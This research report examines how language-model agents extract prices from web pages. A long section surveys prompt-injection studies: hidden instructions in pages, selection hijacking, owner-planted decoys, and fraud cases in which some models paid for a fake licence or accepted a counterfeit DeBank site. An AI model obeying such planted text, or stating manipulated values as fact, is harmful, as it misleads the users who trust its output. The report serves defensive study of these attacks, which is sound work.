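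Colour and highlighting accounted for nearly all of the loss. Removing the marks for bold, italics or crossed-out text made almost no difference, but the task was about emphasis, and crossing text out can also change what a page means. If a price page shows a crossed-out £49 beside £52, a resident can see that £52 is the charge that applies. Plain text keeps both amounts but drops the line, so it no longer shows which one is current.

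Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Editing Canvas*, studied Word, Excel and PowerPoint files whose visible content differs from what software extracts. For example, an Excel cell can store both a formula and an old result. Excel recalculates the formula and shows 57,299, while an extraction tool reads the stored 92,874. Liu and colleagues found 21 mechanisms that produce such differences, and each of the 13 extraction tools they tested was vulnerable to at least one. They also uploaded test files to four commercial AI services, which in 48% to 76% of trials returned the value that a person would not see.

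Switching between three Claude models of different strength did not help, since all three received files through the same extraction software and failed on the same 16 mechanisms. But GLM 5.2 failed on five more mechanisms through its website than through its API. These failures matter to a web survey when a town publishes its charges in a linked spreadsheet.

### Choosing a format and keeping the evidence

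For most town pages, a reasonable default is to run the page's scripts in a browser, then convert the result to Markdown, leaving complicated tables as HTML. The browser can also provide information about how each piece of text appears on screen. Chen and colleagues used such information, including size, position and colour contrast, to separate visible from hidden text.

Many sites put their price lists in panels that stay hidden until a reader clicks, so deleting all hidden text would remove those prices. A builder can instead store the hidden text separately, use it only when the visible text contains no price, and flag any value taken from it.

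A screenshot is worth the extra cost when a page's appearance matters to its meaning, as with a crossed-out price, or when the converted text lacks the value being extracted. The plan can include a branch that reads the page a second time, from a screenshot, in these cases. During the trial run on a few dozen towns, the group should also compare the converted text with the screenshots, especially for pages with tables.

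For each page, the agent should store:

- the HTML as it arrived, and again after the scripts ran
- a screenshot
- the exact text that the model received
- the time, the address requested and the address that finally answered
- the response code, the User-Agent string and the location of the request
- the converter's name, version and settings

Liu and colleagues found that their copy of the converter pandoc extracted a text box placed off the page, while Claude's file reader, which also uses pandoc, never returned it. Saved HTML takes little space. Lane's Time article was 264 KB, so 2,000 pages of that size would take about half a gigabyte.

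Suppose the table of results gives one town's charge as £40 and a resident complains that it is £52. If the stored screenshot shows £40, either the page has changed since the fetch or the agent received a different version, and the time and request details help show which. If the screenshot shows £52 but the stored text does not, the conversion failed, and the two copies of the HTML show whether the agent converted the page before its scripts had run. If £52 is in the text with its label intact, the reading model extracted the wrong amount.

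## Reading values from ordinary pages

A reading model can return a wrong value even when the fetched text is complete and nobody wrote the page to mislead. The garden-waste survey could run into at least six errors of this kind (the examples are invented):

| Error | On the page | In the record |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong one of several similar values | £52 a year; £37 for a replacement bin | Annual charge: £37 |
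| Last year's price | £49 for 2025/26; £52 from April 2026 | Annual charge: £49 |
| Guess for a missing field | Nothing about second bins | Second bin: £52 |
| Wrong unit or date format | £4.50 a month; service starts 03/04/2026 | Annual charge: £4.50; start date: 4 March |
| Incomplete list | Tuesday in the north of town, Thursday in the south | Collection day: Tuesday |
| Memory in place of the page | £52 a year | Annual charge: £45, from an old page in the model's training data |

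A schema check would accept all of these wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) notes that invented values are harder to spot in structured records than in free text, because they look correct. It covers 21 models and reports an accuracy of 0.830 for values extracted from text, which means about one value in six was wrong. Larger models were not reliably better. The texts were not web pages, so these results are only a rough guide to the survey.

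### Similar values, gaps and incomplete lists

Extraction software confused similar values before language models existed. Kositsyna and Lloret-Gazo (2026) point out in *Web Price Extraction* that software looking for a price has to rule out weights, ratings and quantities. Their system splits a page into fragments and uses rules rather than a language model to judge which one holds the price. Automatic tuning raised its precision from 77.2% to 87.3%, but about one in eight of the prices it returned was still wrong.

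A language model can use the words around an amount to identify it, but if a page lists charges for two years, "annual charge" fits both. The question should therefore name the year and specify the charge for a first bin. The model can copy units and dates as the page shows them, such as "£4.50" and "month", and leave ordinary code to convert them. The code can read every town's dates in British order, so that 03/04/2026 always means 3 April.

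The model may omit a value that is on the page or invent one that isn't. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson and Pennington, 2026), a benchmark of 35 PDFs and 12,867 fields, scores these two errors separately. The distinction matters for the survey because an omission leaves a visible gap, while an invented charge goes into the average. The schema should offer "not stated" as an answer, so the model never has to supply a number. It should also treat "free" as a charge of £0. Bohra and colleagues found their agent often replied "I don't know" to yes-or-no questions when the correct answer was no.

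Asking for too many fields at once also causes failures, though five should be few enough to avoid them. None of the models that Ferguson and Pennington tested produced valid output for a financial form with 369 fields.

Incomplete lists are hard to notice because every item in them may be correct. WebLists, a benchmark by Bohra and colleagues, tests for this on the live websites of 50 cloud-software companies. The four tasks for each company are to extract all job adverts, the job adverts in one category or place, blog posts, and customer testimonials, for a total of 12,137 rows across all companies. A script for each site collects the current rows before a test, so the answer key stays up to date.

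A commercial search assistant found 3.3% of the rows, although it correctly answered 42% of single questions about the same companies. OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, was tested only on the job adverts. It found 8% of them and returned nothing for 20 of the 50 companies. Bohra and colleagues' own agent, which turns its first steps into a program, found 86.8% of the job adverts but only 53.5% of the testimonials, which vary more in layout. The row scores are lenient because a row counts as found if one of its columns matches.

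The collection-day field has the same problem on a small scale. A town with two districts may have two correct days, and if the schema has room for only one, the answer will be incomplete.

### Memory against the page

A model may have seen an older copy of a town's page during training. To test whether what a model learned in training overrides the page it is given, researchers change a fact in the supplied text and count how often the model returns the changed version. For extraction, the changed version is the right answer because the task is to report what is on the page.

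In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) ran this test with 450 facts, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each question came with one sentence that gave a false answer. The table shows how often each model followed that sentence. The first two columns cover the 150 most famous facts, and the third covers 100 facts of mixed fame.

| Model | Sentence and question only | After the model had given its own answer | Told to use only the document |
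|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 71.7% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 71.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 94.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 43.4% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 53.8% | 100% |

The instruction made the largest difference. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge instead, they followed the same sentences 6% to 71% of the time. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports a similar result for eight models told to answer only from a document that contradicted a fact they remembered. They followed the document 95% to 99% of the time, and none of the remaining answers defended the remembered fact.

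These tests make memory look slightly weaker than it is. Without any document, the five models in the table answered correctly on only 40% to 62% of the 450 facts, so many trials had no correct memory for the document to override. But a single sentence is weaker evidence than a whole page. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on false claims about capital cities. Replacing a bare statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens raised every model's probability of following the text, by a median of 0.19.

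Older models sometimes answered from memory even when the document was right and their memory was wrong. In *ClashEval* (2024), they did this in 4% to 7% of cases, and in another 6% to 10% they gave an answer that matched neither the document nor their memory.

The reading model should therefore be instructed to use only the page, and each page should get a fresh call that contains no earlier answers. The fixed plan already works this way. A step-by-step agent that has guessed a town's charge before opening its page is closer to the case in the middle column of the table.

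The opposite risk is that a model follows the page without mentioning that something looks wrong. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five models multiple-choice questions that all of them could answer, each with a text that supported a wrong option. On most of the question sets, the models usually chose the wrong option, and only about a third of all responses mentioned a conflict. Gemini and two open-weight models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the explanation shown to the user.

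Models that mentioned a conflict were also much more likely to keep their remembered answer. This would be good behaviour in an adviser, but in an extraction task it produces the wrong value. A schema can include one field for the amount on the page and another for any doubt about it. If the only field is for a number, the model has nowhere to record the doubt.

Current models can accept implausible numbers just as readily. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 were each given ten trials with a spreadsheet total inflated a thousandfold, and they repeated it every time.

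Memory can also affect a model's accuracy without supplying its answer. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects and replaced the names, numbers and dates with invented ones. They asked models 12 questions about each original and each of its ten rewritten versions. Models rarely answered with the real facts that had been replaced, but they were less accurate on the rewritten versions, even on questions whose answers the text states outright. On those questions, accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B Think and 7.0 for GPT-OSS 20B.

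Both models are small, and a larger one may lose less accuracy. But the result suggests that tests on famous subjects overstate how well a model will read a page about a town absent from its training data. Memory seems to affect guesses at missing fields less. When the text didn't answer a simple question, each model's accuracy differed by less than three points between the real and invented versions.

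False input need not make a model's output much worse. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models write text from true and false data. The main judge, itself a language model, rated the text from false data only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale. Another judge model found a gap three to four times as large, which is still small.

For the survey, then, memory is probably a smaller danger than two similar amounts on one page.

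### A model on every page, or a rule for every site

The garden-waste program calls a reading model for each page. Having a model write an extraction rule once for a whole site is cheaper. According to *Cross-Domain Web Information Extraction at Pinterest* (2025), the median page contains about 20,000 tokens of HTML. At that size, the survey's 2,000 pages come to an affordable 40 million tokens before cleaning, but ten million product pages would come to 200 billion.

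The two methods also fail differently. Suppose 300 of the towns bought their websites from the same supplier and share a layout. A reading model that gets 3% of the pages wrong will produce about nine wrong charges with no obvious pattern. A rule that picks the replacement-bin row will produce the same 300 wrong charges every time it runs.

The rule does more damage, but its error is easier to find. Someone who checks 20 of the 300 pages will see it on the first one, but has about a 53% chance of missing all nine of the reading model's errors.

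Rules can also fail on only some of a site's pages. In *Co-Scraper*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had models write a program from three sample pages of a site, then ran it on similar pages. They tested on about 21,000 pages from SWDE, a collection of saved pages on subjects such as universities, books and restaurants. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, F1 on the sample pages was 95% to 99.6%. Across the wider set, the programs got 90% to 93% of fields exactly right, but every field right on only 69% to 78% of pages. In nearly all the failures, the program returned no part of the correct value.

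A record is less likely to be entirely correct than any one of its fields. If each of five fields is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of records. A survey of 2,000 towns with that field accuracy would have at least one wrong value for about 820 of them.

*PACE* (Liu and Srikanth, 2026) restricts what the model can write. GPT-5.4 uses a few pages from a publisher to fill in a configuration that specifies where the content is, what to leave out and what to try if the first rule finds nothing. A fixed program then applies the configuration to new pages without calling a model.

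| Content | Measure | PACE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article text, 16 news publishers | F1 | 0.976 | 0.980 (hand-written parsers) |
| Metadata, such as author and date | Accuracy | 0.755 | 0.574 (Trafilatura) |
| Tables | F1 | 0.929 | 0.461 (Trafilatura) |
| Images | F1 | 0.516 | 0.318 (Trafilatura) |

The first row covers 71 articles and shows that a model can nearly match people who write parsers by hand. But finding the body of an article is easier than finding one charge among several. The metadata row is closer to what the survey needs, and about a quarter of those values didn't match the reference answers. GPT-5.4 also wrote the reference answers for metadata and tables, so a mistake it makes consistently could count as correct.

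Direct comparisons of LLM agents and scripts are small and give mixed results. *Beyond BeautifulSoup* (2026) counts a run as successful only if the output is complete and correct. On simple pages, Claude succeeded in 100% of runs and scripts written with the BeautifulSoup library in 93%. On complex pages, the scripts succeeded in 80% of runs, Claude in 57%, and another agent, Simular.ai, in 100%. The choice of agent therefore mattered at least as much as the choice between agents and scripts.

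### LiveWeb-IE and rules written from screenshots

Saved pages such as those in SWDE can be many years old. Yang and colleagues built LiveWeb-IE to test rule-writing on current websites. It has 342 requests for 15 live sites whose owners gave permission. The requests cover only facts that are unlikely to change, so the answers should stay valid when a site's layout changes. Each method writes its rules from the first page in a group of similar pages, then applies them to the others.

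The requests have four difficulty levels. The F1 scores below are for AutoScraper (an earlier rule-writing method) using Gemini 2.5 Flash, and for six computer-science graduates. The graduates wrote scripts for 120 of the requests without AI help.

| Level | Request | Garden-waste equivalent | AutoScraper | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | One field, one value | The annual charge | 37% | 87% |
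| II | Several fields, one value each | The charge and the start date | 34% | 86% |
| III | One field, a list of values | Every collection day | 10% | 89% |
| IV | Several fields, a list for each | Every district and its collection day | 10% | 84% |

People did about equally well at all four levels, while AutoScraper mostly failed on lists.

Yang and colleagues' own method uses screenshots to decide which part of the HTML to examine. A model first turns the request into a list of fields, then searches screenshots of successive parts of the page for the one that contains each field. Software draws numbered boxes around the candidate items in that screenshot, and the model chooses the boxes that hold the right values. Finally, the software finds the DOM elements behind those boxes, and the model writes an XPath rule from the nearby HTML. In the garden-waste case, the model would find the £52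 beside "annual charge" in a screenshot before reading any HTML.

The method's best overall F1 was 48.6%, with GPT-4o, while people scored 86.6%. On levels III and IV, it beat AutoScraper by about 35 points with the same model. The screenshots account for only part of this lead. Without the steps that choose a region and pick the boxes, the method still scored 43.2%, while AutoScraper's overall precision and recall were 29% and 33%.

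Yang and colleagues also tried having a model read each page directly. This took much longer, and performance dropped sharply on level IV, where the model had to write out every value itself.

Tests on old pages can overstate how well a method works on current ones. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues took 100 pages from ten SWDE sites, saved in the early 2010s, and found their November 2025 versions. They kept only pages on which the requested values had not changed. The three methods that write rules from HTML lost an average of 15.1 points of F1 on the newer versions with GPT-4o and 17.5 with Qwen 2.5 72B. The screenshot method lost 8.2 and 8.6 points, respectively.

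Most of the loss came from values that the method failed to extract. AutoScraper's precision with GPT-4o stayed at 99%, but its recall fell from 91% to 77%. The methods were tested on each version of the pages, so the figures mainly show that modern pages are harder to write rules for, not how quickly an existing rule breaks. Because SWDE's pages are older, Wang and colleagues' results on them are probably better than they would be on today's sites.

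Scores for 2026 models on LiveWeb-IE and WebLists are hard to find. The closest substitute is Wang and colleagues' test of Gemini 3.5 Flash. Current models very likely do better than GPT-4o did on the live sites.

In the garden-waste survey, an extraction rule makes sense only for groups of towns whose pages share a layout, and it needs testing on pages that weren't used to write it. For the other towns, a model needs to read the pages.

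### When the page is easier to read

The number of errors also depends on how a site presents its facts. Elnaffar and Rashidi (2026), in *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents*, built two versions of one online shop with the same products, prices and stock. The ordinary version kept its product data in JavaScript. The rebuilt version also supplied the data in JSON-LD, a standard format for machine-readable facts in a page. It had clearer labels for buttons and fields, and dates showing how current its information was.

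Browser agents based on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast each attempted five tasks ten times on each version, for 300 runs in total.

| Result | Ordinary shop | Rebuilt shop |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 74 of 150 | 134 of 150 |
| Partly correct | 43 | 3 |
| Failed | 33 | 13 |

In many of the partly correct runs, the agent found the right page or product but returned incomplete information. Extracting product details improved most, from 23% fully correct to 100%. A question about shop policy improved only from 73% to 80%, which could be chance. The policy question is the closest to reading a town's page, where the answer is usually in a sentence or two of text.

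Elnaffar and Rashidi designed both shops and changed many features at once, so their experiment can't show which change helped. *Structured Linked Data as a Memory Layer for Agent-Orchestrated Retrieval* (2026) separates two of them. Over 349 questions, the average accuracy score was 3.62 with plain HTML, 3.89 with JSON-LD added and 4.69 with more thoroughly redesigned pages. JSON-LD alone accounted for about a quarter of the improvement.

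The consumer group's program can look for JSON-LD on each town's page before it strips out the scripts. If the JSON-LD labels £52 as the price of garden-waste collection, the program can copy that value without using a model. It should still keep the visible text, because a town may update the price that residents see and forget the one in the code.

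## Pages that carry text meant to change the output

Some pages contain text planted to change what a model returns. When it works, a fixed plan still runs normally. If a hidden line on a town's page makes the reading model return £0 for garden waste collection, the program's log looks the same as it would for a town that collects it for free. The planted text doesn't have to be an instruction. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents, points out that a plan can follow the user's steps exactly and still use a value that an attacker chose, such as the account number for a payment.

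### Three kinds of damage

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to corrupt values without changing the plan. The agent in the paper hides untrusted parts of a page from its main model and sends questions about them to a separate model, which must answer in a set form such as a number or a date. That model is in the same position as the reading model in a fixed plan. The researchers assume the worst case, that an attacker can make the separate model return any answer that fits the form.

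The simplest attack corrupts a single value. In their example, the agent queries the model about whether a software issue is marked as critical, and the model answers yes instead of no. In the garden-waste survey, a similar attack would change the result from £52 to £0.

In selection hijacking, an agent has to choose one of several items, and text in one of them makes the model choose that item. Piet and colleagues give the example of a shopper who wants a watch from a well-known brand, but a seller's planted text leads the agent to buy a copy from a less reputable brand. In a garden-waste plan, the reading model might have to choose which of four documents on a town's site lists the current charges. If planted text makes it choose an old price list, every value for that town will be wrong even though each matches its source document.

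Ordinary code can prevent some of these errors. Piet and colleagues describe a review that instructs the model to ignore a shopper's $200 budget and buy $2,000 headphones. A fixed plan can compare the price with the budget in code, and no review can affect that comparison. But planted text could still influence which pair under $200 the model judges best.

Aggregate manipulation skews a total, an average or an overall judgement drawn from many items. For example, one review might contain an instruction to count every review of that product as positive. If the model reads all the reviews in one call, the instruction could change the whole result. Nikolić and colleagues' agent reads each review in a separate call, so the instruction can affect only the review that contains it, and an attacker would need to control a large share of the reviews to skew the overall result.

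The garden-waste program also reads each page separately. Suppose the true average charge across *n* towns is £52. If *k* typical pages return *v* instead of the true charge, the average moves by

*k*(*v* − 52)/*n*.

With 2,000 towns, one page that returns £0 lowers the average by 2.6p. If the schema rejects anything above £200, one page can raise the average by at most 7.4p, and raising it by £5 would take 68 pages. Without an upper limit, a single value of £100,000 would raise the average by about £50.

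This calculation assumes the attacker must plant text on each page separately. If 300 towns bought their websites from one supplier, a line in a shared footer could set all 300 charges to £0 and lower the average by £7.80. Rankings are easier to distort than averages, because a single false £0 puts a town at the top of a list of the cheapest.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that models can also mistake ordinary page text for trusted information, such as an author's name. It found that defences that only separate instructions from data mostly fail to stop this, so a fixed plan does not prevent it.

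### Tests that score the answer

Security tests of web agents usually count harmful actions. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), one such benchmark, measures harm over the agent's whole course of action rather than from any single output. Tests that check whether an answer changed are more useful for extraction, but there are few of them.

In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) tested whether hidden instructions in web pages affect the summaries that models write. They made 141 pages, such as product listings and news articles, and a copy of each with an instruction that visitors could not see. They hid the instructions in eight ways, including HTML comments, transparent text and the description tag that search engines read. Each model received both the HTML and the visible text and wrote a one-paragraph summary, which was then checked manually to see whether the instruction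 had affected it.

The hidden instruction noticeably changed 41 of 140 summaries (29%) by Llama 4 Scout and 22 of 140 (16%) by Gemma 9B. All of these changes came from four of the eight hiding places. In the one example Verma and Yadav print, the instruction was to write like a pirate, and the summary changed tone but still described the page correctly. They also mention factual errors but do not count them separately, so these percentages don't measure how often the planted text produced false statements. Both models are now old.

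More recently, in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 100 different planted instructions from real websites and had 13 models summarise the pages in four formats, 5,200 runs in total. They checked every summary by hand.

| Models | Runs | Followed the planted instruction | Pointed it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, open | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium, open | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% |
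| Large, open | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Closed, such as GPT | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% |

In six runs, the model warned about the planted instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

The format mattered about as much as the model. Models followed 3.9% of the instructions when they received plain text, 1.1% with HTML and 0.2% with the complete server response. Plain text lacks the HTML markup that shows a passage is hidden, so the passage looks like any other sentence. About a fifth of the HTML runs failed because the page was too long for the model, but excluding them raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%.

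This is a problem for extraction agents, which usually convert pages to text first. On plain text, small models followed 8.0% of the instructions, and the other groups followed between 2.4% and 3.4%. Text conversion presumably removed some of the 100 instructions, such as any in HTML comments, so the rate among those that reached a model would be higher.

These figures could be too high for the survey, because many of the instructions ask for nonsense or a different task, and a schema would reject most such answers. They could also be too low, since someone who wanted to change a particular price could write a more suitable instruction.

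### How common planted instructions are

Khodayari and colleagues also measured how often such instructions appear on the web. They searched 1.2 billion pages from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about it. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million.

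Those pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the crawl (a host is roughly one website). At that rate, a survey of 2,000 town websites would have about a 2% chance of including one of them. The true rate is higher, because the search covered only known phrases and missed most instructions in other languages, in images or in unusual wording. Rates were higher for shopping sites and job listings and low for banking sites.

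The instructions tend to stay in place. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction at that time. Khodayari and colleagues also cite a Google study that found a 32% rise in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026.

To study what the instructions were for, Khodayari and colleagues added results from two services that scan internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387. The counts below overlap because one instruction can have several aims. The last column is an inference from how the garden-waste program works.

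| Aim | Instructions | Likely effect on a record |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model, mostly by asking for nonsense | 8,894 | A rejected answer, or a random number that passes the check |
| Restrict the reuse of personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 | A refusal, stored as a missing value |
| Expose AI visitors, for example with a code word | 3,096 | A stray word in a free-text field |
| Replace the task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | Hard to predict |
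| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | A biased choice or description |
| Obtain secrets from the agent | 13 | None, if the reading model has no secrets |

Promotion is the most worrying of these for a price comparison, and it accounted for about a tenth of the instructions. About half of the instructions were in HTTP headers, the information a server sends with a page. A program that passes only the page's text to the model would discard those instructions.

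Some planted text is used for fraud. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes two cases the company found on live websites. One site posed as the documentation for a software package, and its hidden text presented buying a $3 licence key as the way to fix an error. Zscaler gave an agent a payment tool and tested it with 26 models, using no real money. Four of the models paid, which a model that can only read pages could not have done.

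The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its hidden text presented it as the official site. For this site, Zscaler scored the agent's answer rather than an action. When the agent also received the real DeBank site, none of the 26 models accepted the fake one. GPT-5.4 accepted it when the agent had other web sources but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the fake page was the only source. Zscaler reports no result for the fake page without its hidden text, so the imitation may have contributed as much to these two errors as the hidden text did.

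The DeBank case is relevant to agents that have to find their own sources. If the consumer group had only a list of town names, its program would have to decide which website was official, and a fake site could supply all five fields. The program doesn't have to make that decision if it starts from a trusted list of web addresses.

Both fraudulent sites also put false claims in JSON-LD, the machine-readable data that the program might copy without using a model. Planted instructions have no effect on copying, but the copied price could still be false because whoever controls the page also controls its JSON-LD.

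### When the site owner is the adversary

Security research on web agents mostly concerns people who post on sites they don't own, such as reviewers, advertisers and sellers. Nikolić and colleagues, like Piet and colleagues, assume the site owner is trustworthy. They note that half of all internet traffic goes to about 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organisations with good reasons to protect their content. They also argue that a malicious site is unsafe to visit whatever the agent's design, because it can do harm as soon as it loads.

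These reasons are weaker for extraction. A shop owner risks little by misleading an agent that copies prices into a comparison table, because the agent is not a customer and the real customers never see the hidden text. Khodayari and colleagues found that 81% of the planted instructions in the crawl were in the site's own content. Another 18% were in material that sites host for others, such as job adverts, and only 2% were in comments and similar posts. One owner can repeat an instruction across thousands of pages, which inflates the 81%, but counted by host, site operators were responsible on 179 of the 285.

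Many of these owners want to keep AI systems from collecting their content. In 2025, Brach, Petrik and colleagues tested how well a site could do this while its pages still looked normal to visitors (*Ghosts in the Markup*). They had three models extract fields from 15 recipe pages and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. The scores are averages over the three models.

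| Protection on the recipe pages | Correct from HTML | Correct from Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 85.8% |
| Planted instruction | 70.7% | 22.9% |
| Hidden decoy content | 25.2% | 20.8% |
| Scrambled page code and planted instruction | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Scrambling caused nearly all of the drop in the last row, since it reduced the HTML score to 0.4% without any instruction. The planted instruction asked for a translation into French, so some answers marked wrong may have been correct but in French, though a price would still match after translation. On 100 invented personal profiles, the instruction alone made almost no difference.

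Brach and colleagues used models that are now old, and their software passed on text that a browser would have hidden. An agent that keeps only visible text should avoid most of the decoys. Even so, the experiment shows that a page's owner can ruin extraction without adding anything a visitor would notice.

An exact-match score does not distinguish a missing answer from a false one, but the difference matters for the survey. Scrambled text will often produce a gap or an obviously broken value, while decoy content can produce a plausible charge that goes straight into the results. If the program detects scrambled text or decoy content on a town's site, it should mark the town as "refused".

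Other owners want AI systems to use their content, but in ways that favour them. Some sites publish llms.txt, a file that guides language models through the site. Chen and colleagues found one on 17% of the 6,648 popular domains they examined. On about 70 sites, the file included directions on how to describe the site, which of its pages to prefer over outside sources, or which of its products to recommend.

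Chen and colleagues had models answer 118 questions about 59 of these sites, with and without the relevant direction. Including the direction raised the share of answers that followed it by 6.9 percentage points, or by 6.7 points when the models were warned that the retrieved text was untrusted. They tested only open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and stronger models may behave differently. An extraction agent can avoid this influence by not giving the file to its reading model.

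Few towns would have a reason to add text to their pages to sway a survey of garden-waste charges. Shops have a much clearer motive, because a price comparison can send them customers.

### Whether the damage is bounded

A fixed plan arguably already limits the harm. Nikolić and colleagues argue that a single corrupted value usually makes an agent less useful without breaching security, unless the agent then acts on the wrong item. This is true of agents whose main danger lies in their actions. In the garden-waste program, planted text can affect only the record for its own page.

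But the records are all that the program produces. An agent that misreads one review while ordering headphones may still get the shopper a good pair, but if the garden-waste agent misreads an annual charge, anyone who looks up that town in the table gets the wrong figure. Nikolić and colleagues note that earlier work deals with corrupted values partly by asking users to confirm sensitive actions. That helps little here, because saving a charge is a routine step that the survey repeats thousands of times.

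Planted errors can also do more damage than the same number of accidental ones. Some accidental errors are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel out in an average. Someone who plants text can choose which page and field to target, and whether the error is too high or too low. If a website compares ten shops' prices for the same phone, one false low price is enough to put the wrong shop first.

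## Pages that state false or conflicting facts

A model that reads a town's web page perfectly will still return an outdated charge if the town hasn't updated the page. The correction has to come from another source, usually a second page. A person or a program has to choose that page, which may conflict with the first.

### Choosing the page

The consumer group has a trusted web address for each town, but its program would have to search the web to check a charge or fill a gap. The results might include a news report from last year, a comparison site and a page for another town with the same name. Each could be accurate and still give the wrong answer to the group's question.

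In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested search agents with misleading material. They rewrote benchmark questions so that the answers changed, then added factual documents about the rewritten questions to the collection the agents searched. The agents' accuracy on the original questions fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across 12 model-benchmark pairings, and by 17.3 points in the worst case. Accuracy fell more when the distracting document looked more like an answer.

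A builder can guard against this by having the reading model return the town, service and year that each amount applies to. Ordinary code can then discard any amount that doesn't match the request.

### Who is responsible for a false page

Piet and colleagues call exposure to misinformation "a property of the information environment" and consider it a matter of information integrity, separate from agent security. In their example, someone adds positive reviews to the second-best headphones in a shop. The reviews could mislead a human shopper too, and changing how the agent plans its actions would not help. They want separate mechanisms to verify content.

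There is a good practical case for separating extraction from correction. Anyone can test an extractor that only reports what the page states by comparing its answers with the page. If the extractor also corrects apparent errors, a reviewer can't easily tell a correction from a misreading, and the model may replace a new price on the page with an old one from its training data.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), by contrast, find fault with the agent in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* They use the term endorsement for an agent turning manipulated web content into a claim, recommendation or action that it presents for the user to trust. Users have to judge the sources in a list of search results themselves, but an agent's answer replaces that judgement. In their tests, described below, some models endorsed almost none of the false claims they encountered, while others endorsed nearly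 a third. If the pages were entirely at fault, the models should have endorsed false claims at about the same rate.

A German court has treated AI summaries similarly. In May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, issued an interim injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Searches for a publisher's name with the German word for "scam" had produced summaries that linked the publisher to subscription traps. Google argued that it only displayed other people's information and did not adopt it as its own, but the court held that the summaries were Google's own content. The court also rejected the defence that users have a duty to check, as Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*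 (2026).

The ruling doesn't settle the question for an agent that accurately copies a false page. The publishers said Google's AI had mixed in facts about unrelated companies, and one of the court's reasons was that the summaries contained claims found in none of the cited pages, which is a failure of fidelity. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports another reason, that victims would otherwise have no legal remedy, but when the page itself is false, they may have one against its publisher.

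An agent can report what appeared on a page or state it as fact. If the town's page is out of date, "On 3 December the town's page gave £52" is still true, but "The annual charge is £52" is false, and whoever publishes it has vouched for it. Piet and colleagues' position fits an agent that makes the first kind of statement. The consumer group's readers want to know what they will pay, so its table will make the second kind, and the group can't leave it to somebody else to check whether the pages are true.

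### One false article among thousands

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, measured how well search agents cope with a single false source. They had GPT-5 invent four small worlds, with a total of 77 websites and 15,476 articles about fictional laws, companies and events. They designed about 43% of the sites to have low credibility. They then wrote questions with known answers and removed any that GPT-5 could often answer without searching, which left 587. An agent could search and read articles for up to 100 rounds. In the agent's instructions, Shah and Ozgur warned that some sources were unreliable and advised it to compare several.

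Each agent answered every question ten times under normal conditions and ten times with one false article at the top of its first search results. The rest of the collection stayed the same.

| Model | Correct, normal search | Correct, one false article ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
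| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The false article barely changed how much the agents investigated. GPT-5 made an average of 6.61 searches and article reads with it and 6.45 without it. The models' stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, stayed high while their accuracy fell sharply.

One question was about the maximum penalty under an invented law. At least four articles gave the true figure, $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million, cited a nonexistent study and called the true figure a common mistake. GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure.

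People using the same search tool got 98% right under normal conditions and 93% with the false article, so the questions were answerable. But this test covered only 50 questions. People also saw each question under both conditions, so some may have remembered an answer.

Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* describes similar behaviour in two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. When a search returned a document written to support a particular wrong answer, the models gave that answer to about 80% of the questions. They also searched less and reported higher confidence. When the false documents were mixed in with more than 100,000 others, the larger model gave the planted answer 22.9% of the time, presumably because it often didn't find them.

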